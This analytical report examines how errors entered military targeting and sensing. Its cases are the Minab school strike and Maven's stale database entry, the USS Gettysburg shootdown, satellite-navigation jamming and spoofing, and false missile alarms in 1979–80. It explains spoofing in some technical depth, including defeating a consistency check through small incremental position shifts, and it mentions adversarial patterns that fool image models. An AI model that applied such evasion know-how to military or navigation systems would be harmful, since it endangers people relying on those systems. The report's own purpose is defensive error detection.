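The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. A fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to preliminary Pentagon findings reported by the New York Times and cited in Defense One (2026). Commercial satellite images support this, showing separate walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the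 ground.

In 2019, almost seven years before the strike, a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged a remark about them. The analyst's system had no link to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the information for targeting. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

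That main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of this work, but the transition is years behind schedule. The Decoder also reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Minab was probably not the only site with an outdated entry.

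NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is puzzling because imagery taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the markings had already been visible for at least a year. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show them, or perhaps nobody was looking for signs of a school.

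In late February 2026, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was choosing targets for the opening attack. The IRGC's naval division was high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. People involved in the inquiry said that preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

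Planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes per target. Centcom presumably had several teams working in parallel, but analysts would still not have had time to get a new satellite image of every site.

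### Many reviews, one premise

A target normally passes through a series of steps that the military calls the *kill chain*. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all take part. So many people might seem certain to notice a school. Suppose five reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing it, independently of one another. The chance that all five miss it is then

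0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01,

or about one in a hundred. But if all five rely on the same database entry and none of them consults another source, the error will survive almost every time. Adding a sixth reviewer who reads the same entry would hardly help.

This is a common-mode error, and the accounts of Minab fit it well. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at every stage. A lawyer could have applied the law correctly and still approved the strike, because the site was wrongly described as an IRGC facility.

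US doctrine includes an optional step, *target vetting*, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and could have exposed the false premise. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets beforehand, but it remains unclear whether that review included vetting.

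The Pentagon had also built up teams to reduce civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Their programme started in 2022 and called for detailed mapping of civilians before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Trump administration ended it in 2025. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that the Pentagon reduced the staff of several such teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team shrank from 10 people to one, as *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) had already reported in July. The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

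Officials involved in the inquiry said that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning, so more staff alone might not have changed the outcome. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but it probably had a better chance than the other steps because the team would have started by asking where civilians were rather than by confirming a target record.

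### How strong is the evidence?

The physical evidence is the strongest part of the case. Satellite images show that the school was separate from the base and looked like a school. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, Drop Site obtained pictures of missile fragments from the site, and an independent weapons inspector identified them as apparent remains of Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to possess.

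A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". If so, the mistake came before launch. Early reports had described a strike aimed at the nearby base, so a missile might have gone astray, for instance because of a false navigation signal. Hindustan Times reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

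American officials have said little on the record. President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he said nobody might ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says he also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Cooper may be right that the neighbouring base was in use, but that would not make a walled-off school part of it.

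Unnamed officials are the main source for the account of what went wrong inside the military, including the analyst's note, the high confidence during the reviews, the missing civilian-harm check and the overreliance on Maven. These officials had direct knowledge of the inquiry but said they could share only part of it. Many outlets have repeated their statements, but most of these articles trace back to Bloomberg and so add little independent confirmation. Two findings have broader support. The New York Times separately reported that outdated data were a cause, and NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible.

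The full report may settle some of these points. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, however, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was ongoing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed an article from The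 Atlantic.

### Was AI to blame?

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said that humans were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The later accounts support them on the central point, since people maintained the database and failed to correct it. Crootof places Minab in a series of mistaken American strikes, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people. The series shows that armed forces can hit the wrong building without Maven.

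Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, also puts the responsibility on the military, saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In his view, targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

Officials from the inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg describe a larger role for the software. They said some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The officials did not know why the personnel expected this. If the officials are right, automation bias made the outdated entry more dangerous, because staff who might have checked it thought Maven had already done so.

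Palantir, the company that makes Maven, rejects the blame. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for finding flaws in them, and that there is no evidence that its software failed at Minab. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may therefore be right about its obligations even if the officials are right about what happened at Centcom. Someone still had to tell the users that Maven did not check how old its sources were, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

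Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the usual question, whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target, is too narrow. AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions under which people make judgements. The obvious change is speed, and Cooper has said that AI helps his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One concludes from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. In November, former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

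Bad information and bad inference require different reforms. If Maven had mislabelled a current photograph of the school as a barracks, developers would need to retrain or replace the model. If the model's output was reasonable given a false database entry, retraining would not help, and the military would need to correct the entry and change how it maintains the database. The public evidence strongly suggests that bad information was the cause at Minab, but it does not show what else the software contributed, such as whether Maven ranked the site higher than human planners would have.

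### Why the model raises no alarm

An outdated entry usually looks exactly like a current one. It has the same format, a plausible description and valid coordinates, so a method that flags unfamiliar inputs will not detect it. A model's confidence score does not help either if the model assumes the entry is true when calculating the score.

Designers can avoid this by making the software treat the entry as evidence, not as fact. Suppose that entries of a certain kind are right 95% of the time. The odds that a listed site is military are then 19 to 1. A new photograph shows a football pitch and play markings, which (in this example) are 50 times as common at schools as at military sites. If the site must be one or the other, the new odds are

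19 × 1/50 = 0.38,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.38 / 1.38 ≈ 28%. The photograph has changed the conclusion. But if the software treats the entry as certain, it starts at 100%, and no photograph can lower the figure. Public reporting does not reveal how Maven weighed the Minab entry against other evidence.

### Finding the wrong entry in time

Reference-data errors are easier to detect than most model errors because people can compare the entry with other evidence. Since about 2017, anyone with access to the entry and a recent image of Minab could have seen that they did not match.

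The cheapest check is age. Suppose that 1% of listed sites change their use each year. The chance that an entry has become wrong after n years without an update is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 7% after seven years and 18% after twenty. In a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old entries, about 70 would be wrong. The real rate is unknown and surely varies between a naval base and a rented warehouse, but even a low rate produces many errors in a long list. Software can sort targets by age and send the oldest to an analyst first.

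A rule for flagging old entries would work better if it counted from the newest photograph or report that supports the classification, rather than from the last review. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times, so a rule based on the last review might have treated its entry as up to date. Rechecking the flagged targets can be manageable even shortly before an attack. If the rule flags 300 of 1,000 targets and each takes 20 minutes to check, 25 analysts can finish in four hours, provided that recent images are already available.

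Software can also compare old and new images of a site and report what has changed. A new wall or a painted playground is visible from above, but shadows, seasonal differences and roof repairs can look like relevant changes too, so this check introduces new model errors. It would also miss a change in how a building is used, such as a barracks becoming a clinic, if the outside stayed the same.

Public sources can fill that gap. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing the stored data with services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person to check. Human review is needed because an enemy could register an arms depot as a school. A missing listing also proves little, because public maps leave out many buildings.

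Finally, software can search other internal systems for notes about the same place. This might have been enough to catch the error at Minab, because one of those systems already contained the analyst's 2019 note. The systems would need a shared identifier for each site, or at least reliable coordinates, so that a search for the target also finds such notes.

### What changed in Maven after the strike

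After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World. Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Its software now also helps analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

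Little is known about how well this works. One person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were. Assessing the functions fairly would also require the number of false alarms and, above all, the number of wrong entries they missed. The military could estimate how many they miss by hiding entries it knows to be outdated among real ones and counting how many the software finds. Some defence officials and outside experts still think a repeat of Minab is likely, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*.

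Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school that MIDB lists as a barracks, an analyst can remove the target from the current plan, but the MIDB entry stays wrong until someone changes it. Another command using MIDB next year, perhaps with different software, would still receive the old classification. The analyst's 2019 warning failed in the same way, because the correction never reached the database that planners used.

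## How are false sensor readings and false navigation signals noticed?

Cameras, radars and satellite receivers can supply false information, so checking an old database entry against a new photograph helps only if the photograph is accurate. In *Stellar Deception*, an opinion article about attacks on spacecraft, Reese and Nemr point out that victims of an outage know something is wrong, but victims of manipulated data may not. In their hypothetical example, attackers falsify a satellite's readings about its own condition. Technicians on the ground believe the readings and fire a thruster in response, which sends the satellite tumbling out of control.

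People usually discover a false reading by comparing it with a second source that does not share the fault. How hard that is depends on why the reading is false.

### Faults, natural effects and deception

A sensor can give false readings because it is broken or badly adjusted. If a radar antenna has slipped by one degree, the radar will place an aircraft 100 kilometres away about 1.7 kilometres from its true position. It will misplace every aircraft by the same angle, so a maintenance crew can find the fault by pointing the radar at an object in a known position, such as a mast. Many sensors also test their own circuits and report failures, but these tests may not cover a slipped antenna.

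Natural effects can produce misleading readings even when a sensor works perfectly. Warm air above a cool sea can bend radar waves so that a coastal radar picks up ships far beyond its normal range. Rain, waves and birds also reflect radar. Software can reject many of these echoes because they don't move like the target. A cruise missile, for example, flies at roughly 900 kilometres per hour and a goose at about 60. This test is much less useful for small drones, because many of them fly about as fast as a goose.

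Deception is harder to detect because the adversary can adapt to the checks. Camouflage causes false negatives and decoys cause false positives. An inflatable launcher may look convincing in a photograph, but an infrared camera could expose it if it has no warm engine, and the adversary can then add a heater. Watching the site for several days may still help, since a real launcher leaves wheel tracks and needs fuel and a crew.

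An adversary can paint or print a pattern that disrupts the features an image-recognition model uses, so that the model mislabels a lorry that a person would still recognise. Many such patterns work only from certain distances and angles, so a moving drone has a fair chance of getting a view that the model labels correctly. A radar or a human observer is a stronger check than a second image-recognition model, because a pattern designed for one model sometimes deceives others too.

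### The USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighter jets over the Red Sea. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Gettysburg's first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had ejected just in time. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship also tracked a third jet as a target but did not fire at it.

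Warships have several ways to recognise their own aircraft. With Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), the ship sends a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. Aircraft also report their identity and position over Link 16, a military data network. Both systems had problems on USS Gettysburg, according to the Navy investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and dropped out repeatedly. Sailors described IFF replies that were out of date, did not appear on the display, or did not match the tracks from another network.

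Radar could not make up for this because Gettysburg had reduced the coverage of its main air-search radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators in the ship's combat information centre changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new team did not know IFF was malfunctioning. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi missiles.

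A calculation with invented numbers shows why the operators needed to know about the fault. Suppose that a friendly jet fails to answer a working IFF system 2% of the time, that a missile never answers, and that the operators consider a jet and a missile equally likely. If an object does not answer, the probability that it is a missile is

1 / (1 + 0.02) ≈ 98%.

Now suppose that IFF is out of action half the time. A friendly jet then gives no answer in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 51% of cases, and the probability of a missile is only

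1 / (1 + 0.51) ≈ 66%.

The screen looks the same whether or not the operator knows about the fault. An operator who is unaware of the fault may feel almost certain of what the screen shows, though knowing about it would give them a strong reason to look for other evidence.

### Who noticed, and how late

The crew of the first jet realised what was happening when they saw the missile turn towards them. On the carrier, the first sign of trouble came at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the minute the firing began. Seck recounts that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on an object that others had labelled a missile, and that a voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us". Word spread of a possible friendly-fire incident, but the officer in charge of the group's watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

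Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. That would have been difficult because the two launches were only about a minute apart. There were far better opportunities earlier, since the IFF and Link 16 problems had existed for weeks. The investigators concluded that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

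Some of them may have identified the jet correctly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same combat system, describes several missed warnings in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. By his account, one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the ship detected the jet again, someone labelled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not insist. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on people who knew parts of the story, so these details remain unconfirmed.

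Accounts of the misidentification differ on the role of faulty equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) does not mention it, and attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed, but also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions. The passages quoted by The War Zone count the deficient equipment among the circumstances but hold the captain responsible because he could have understood the problem and reduced the risk.

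The human causes are well supported too. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that night's strikes. A ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. The Navy heavily redacted the published report, which makes it hard to say how much each cause contributed.

### How much of this was AI?

None of the public accounts suggests that machine learning played a part. Gettysburg's combat system, Aegis, is highly automated. The captain decided to fire, but he relied on the picture that Aegis assembled. According to Eyer, Aegis also sends an IFF query before every launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid friendly reply. This safeguard does not work if the aircraft's reply fails to reach the ship.

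Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also blamed the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is automation bias even though no AI was involved. The missing IFF replies count as a sensor error, but a message stuck in the software would be an ordinary bug, which is outside the five classes. Navy officials said the IFF problem also affected other types of ship, so exchanging information between ships would have been a poor check if both had the same fault. They also said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

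### How a receiver calculates its position

Missile-warning satellites can raise false alarms, but false navigation signals affect far more users, because ships, aircraft, drones and guided weapons all use global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each GNSS satellite broadcasts the time and the data needed to calculate the satellite's position. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond.

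The receiver's own clock is too cheap to be accurate to a microsecond, so each measurement contains the same unknown clock error:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error.

A satellite navigation receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. Solving for the clock error also gives it very accurate time, which radios and data networks use to stay synchronised. With five or more satellites, the receiver can check whether all the measurements fit one position. This check exposes a single faulty satellite, but not an attacker who imitates all the satellites consistently.

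Navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. A GPS satellite about 20,000 kilometres away sends a beam equivalent to roughly 500 watts radiated in all directions. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver, a thousand times closer, can match it with a millionth of that power, or about half a milliwatt.

Both jamming and spoofing exploit this weakness. A jammed receiver usually loses its position and reports the loss, so the user knows there is a problem, but a spoofed receiver may continue to show a precise but wrong position. Some attackers jam first, so that the receiver loses the real satellites and locks on to the false signals when it searches again.

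### Strength, direction and movement

A receiver can check for signals that are too strong. Satellite signal strength varies within a fairly narrow range, so a sudden increase is suspicious. This check needs little more than software, and it catches crude attacks. A careful spoofer can keep the power close to normal, though this is difficult to do for many receivers at different distances at once.

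The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can determine a signal's direction from tiny differences in when it reaches each antenna. The receiver can also make itself less sensitive in the attacker's direction, which helps against jamming too. A set of antennas is larger and more expensive than a single ordinary one, which can rule it out for a small drone. An attacker can also make the directions look more realistic by using several transmitters.

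Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. It measures acceleration and rotation, and uses these to calculate how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. Nobody can spoof it by radio, but its errors grow with time. If an accelerometer reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high, the position error after t seconds is approximately

½ × 0.001 × t²,

which is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Inertial navigation is thus a good check on a sudden jump in the GNSS position, but a poor one on a position that has been slightly wrong for hours.

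### A worked consistency check

Navigation software can turn this comparison into a score by squaring the difference between the two positions and dividing it by the expected variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how far the two positions normally differ. Suppose the software compares positions along one line, such as north to south, and expects an error of 20 metres. If the GNSS position suddenly jumps by 100 metres, the score is

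100² / 20² = 10,000 / 400 = 25.

With ordinary, bell-shaped errors, 99.9% of harmless differences score below about 10.8. The jump is well above this threshold, so the software should reject the GNSS position or warn the user. A shift of 15 metres scores

15² / 20² = 225 / 400 ≈ 0.56

and passes easily. In fact, any shift below about 66 metres passes.

A spoofer can exploit this by moving the false position in small steps, because many navigation systems use each accepted GNSS position to correct the inertial one. If the inertial position follows the false signal completely, each new 15-metre step scores 0.56 again, and after 60 steps the vehicle is 900 metres off course without an alarm.

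The software can do better if it keeps an inertial position that GNSS does not correct and tests many comparisons together. Suppose the GNSS position stays 15 metres north of this reference. One such difference is weak evidence of a false signal, but random errors should fall to the south about as often as to the north. If the errors are independent, averaging n differences divides the expected variance by n, so the score rises to n × 0.56 and passes the threshold of 10.8 after 20 comparisons. Real inertial errors are not independent, because a drifting sensor tends to keep drifting the same way, so the software would need more time or would raise more false alarms.

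The expected error also has to be realistic. After a long period of jamming, the inertial position may be uncertain by 100 metres, and the same 100-metre jump would then score only about 1. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller shifts, but even if 99.9% of normal readings pass, a system that checks once per second will raise about 86 false alarms a day.

### Authentication

Cryptography allows a receiver to verify where a signal's content came from. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, has offered this check free to all users since July 2025 through Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, then reveals the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver verifies that the key is genuine, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the code it received earlier.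 A match indicates that the data came from Galileo, because a forger would have had to produce the right code before the key was public.

This protects the content of the message, which includes the satellite's orbit and clock data, but it does not prove that the signal arrived at the right time. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. The codes would still be correct, but the receiver would calculate the wrong distances. The receiver also needs a roughly accurate clock of its own. Otherwise, it could accept a message forged after the key became public.

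Military signals such as GPS's M-code and Galileo's Public Regulated Service encrypt the pattern that receivers use to measure distance. An attacker without the keys cannot generate a convincing signal, though rebroadcasting a recorded one may still work in some circumstances. Armed forces have to distribute the keys securely and keep captured receivers from revealing them. Encryption does not stop an attacker from drowning out the signal, and most merchant ships and airliners near a conflict have no access to military codes.

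### How outsiders can see interference

Outsiders can often observe interference, which is unusual among technical errors. Airliners broadcast their position about twice a second, along with an indicator of its estimated accuracy. Anyone with an inexpensive receiver can collect these broadcasts, and public websites use them to map areas where many aircraft report poor accuracy.

Such maps show jamming better than spoofing, because a spoofed aircraft may report a false position and still rate its accuracy as high. Spoofing can still be obvious when dozens of aircraft seem to jump to the same distant airport or fly in identical circles. Ground stations can also calculate an aircraft's true position by comparing when its broadcast reaches several of them. These methods are less useful for detecting interference at sea level, because an aircraft at 10,000 metres can receive a transmitter some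 400 kilometres away, while a ship at the same place may be below the horizon and out of the signal's reach.

Satellites in low orbit can record interference over areas with few aircraft and estimate the transmitter's location from several measurements. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a receiver on the International Space Station to trace strong interference to a Russian-run air base in Syria. Locating a transmitter does not prove whom its operators were targeting, which makes international rules on GNSS interference harder to apply.

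Reported interference has risen steeply around the Baltic. Aircraft crews reported it to the Swedish Transport Agency 55 times in 2023, 495 times in 2024, and 733 times in 2025 by 28 August. Sweden and several neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. The two sets of figures are not comparable, because a flight can be affected without its crew filing a report. Some of the increase in reports may be because pilots have become more aware of the problem.

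During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime analytics firm Windward counted interference on about 970 ships a day in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz. Two tankers, Front Eagle and Adalynn, collided near the strait on 17 June. Front Eagle's broadcasts had placed it on land in Iran two days earlier, which suggests interference, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement.

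In April 2024, GPS interference prevented two Finnair flights from landing in Tartu, Estonia, and they returned to Helsinki. The approach to Tartu depended on GPS, so Finnair suspended the route for about a month until the airport had an alternative. The pilots noticed the problem in time and had enough fuel to turn back, but a drone or missile may have no pilot and nowhere to return to.

Public data can also cast doubt on a report of interference. A plane carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, landed in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025. The Commission said afterwards that the plane's GPS had been jammed and that Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. The tracking service Flightradar24 responded that the plane had transmitted data indicating good GPS quality throughout the flight. Bulgarian officials later said they had found no evidence of jamming.

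### When software combines several inputs

Many military systems use *sensor fusion* to combine radar, cameras, satellite navigation (GNSS) and reports from other units into one picture. Fusion can expose a false source or spread its error, depending largely on whether the software compares the inputs before merging them.

Suppose a radar places a patrol boat at the 0-metre mark of a channel, with an expected error of 20 metres. The boat's spoofed GNSS receiver reports the 100-metre mark, with an expected error of 5 metres. A common method weights each source by 1 divided by its variance, which gives the radar 1/400 and GNSS 1/25. GNSS then has about 94% of the total weight, and the fused position is at about 94 metres. The false source dominates because it claims to be more precise. If the software first calculates the consistency score, it gets

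100² / (20² + 5²) = 10,000 / 425 ≈ 23.5,

which is far above 10.8. The software can then keep the two positions apart and warn the crew. With only two sources, it knows that at least one is wrong but not which. A third source, such as a bearing to a lighthouse, could settle the question.

AI can also compare inputs that are harder to express in a formula, for example by detecting that a camera shows open water where the GNSS position implies a harbour. But a neural network learns from its training data how much to rely on each source. If GNSS was almost always right in those data, the network may follow it even when the other inputs disagree. Developers can reduce this risk by training and testing the network with falsified inputs, although they may not anticipate the kind of falsification an adversary will use.

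Fusion can also make one report look like several. Say a ship mistakes a jet for a missile and shares the label with two other ships, which pass it on. If the network does not record where the label originated, a fourth ship may count three confirmations. Suppose the label is right 80% of the time, or 4 to 1, and a missile and a jet were equally likely at the start. Three independent reports would raise the odds of a missile to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98%. The fourth ship has only one independent report, so the probability is still 80%.

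Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that AI could repeat such mistakes on a larger scale. It cites the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both crew members, and argues that a failure once confined to a single battery could now recur wherever the same model is in use. The article also describes an invented case in which fusion software labels an allied convoy hostile with 92% confidence. A separate intelligence team, relying on delayed voice messages, recognises the convoy just before the strike. The scenario is not evidence of how often this would happen, but as in the Gettysburg incident, an unambiguous warning came by voice. The article recommends that displays show which sources contributed to a result and when each sensor last updated. On Gettysburg, a visible notice that the IFF data were stale might have given the new shift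 the information it lacked.

Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when the sources disagree. Cruz and colleagues warn that an AI system may choose the wrong action when another system disagrees with it, which may let a threat through. An attacker can protect a missile by falsifying one source if the rule is to hold fire until the sources agree. But if the system fires at anything that doesn't send a friendly reply, it can kill a pilot whose transponder is broken.

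## What do false missile warnings show about detecting errors?

Like the crew of USS Gettysburg, officers in a missile-warning centre must decide whether a threat on a screen is real, but the threat they see may be a nuclear attack. The United States has long compared data from two kinds of sensor before confirming an attack. Under this rule, called *dual phenomenology*, the sensors must detect physically different things, so that a single cause is unlikely to produce false readings in both.

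### How missile warning works

Infrared satellites give the first sign of an attack, because they detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then search for the missile itself. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that radar should detect a missile fired from a submarine within minutes, and an intercontinental missile several minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine's missile takes less, so waiting for the radar leaves leaders less time to decide.

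Both kinds of sensor produce false alarms. The satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so other sources of heat also trigger them. Radar can mistake one object for another. In October 1979, an American radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch and an impact. That year, US officers held 1,544 routine conferences about non-threatening events and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America.

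Four American command posts received the warnings: NORAD (the joint US–Canadian command), the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which controlled the bombers), the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. NORAD also analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three. An officer at SAC could therefore see a submarine attack on two displays, one fed by the sensors and one by NORAD.

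*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a US military instruction from 2011 that still relied on comparing infrared with radar. The military may have replaced the instruction since. It treats some false reports as unavoidable. When missiles threaten troops abroad, it allows more false reports in exchange for speed, because the flights are so short. For attacks on North America, it requires "unambiguous" information, which Hayes considers unrealistic because information is usually degraded in practice.

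### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error in a memo to President Carter, which was forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor data did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. According to Brown, a conference of officers established in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

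This comes closest to a reference-data error, because the system treated stored, fictional data as true. The display offered few clues because the scenario was designed to look like an attack. The officers could detect the error because the simulated data had not reached the direct sensor displays.

Brown's timing may be too favourable. A later summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says that eight minutes after NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with the memo, which was written to reassure the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that NORAD also launched ten fighters and that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

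Software for testing the computers had somehow passed its simulated attack to the live display. Press reports mistakenly blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the Air Force moved such tests to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. This removed the opportunity for the error even though its exact mechanism remained unknown.

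The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter five days after the alarm, once American newspapers had reported it. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything before then.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the next half hour from declassified documents, which disagree about some details. At 2:27, SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut down the engines. SAC's display then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and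 soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each post was seeing a different attack.

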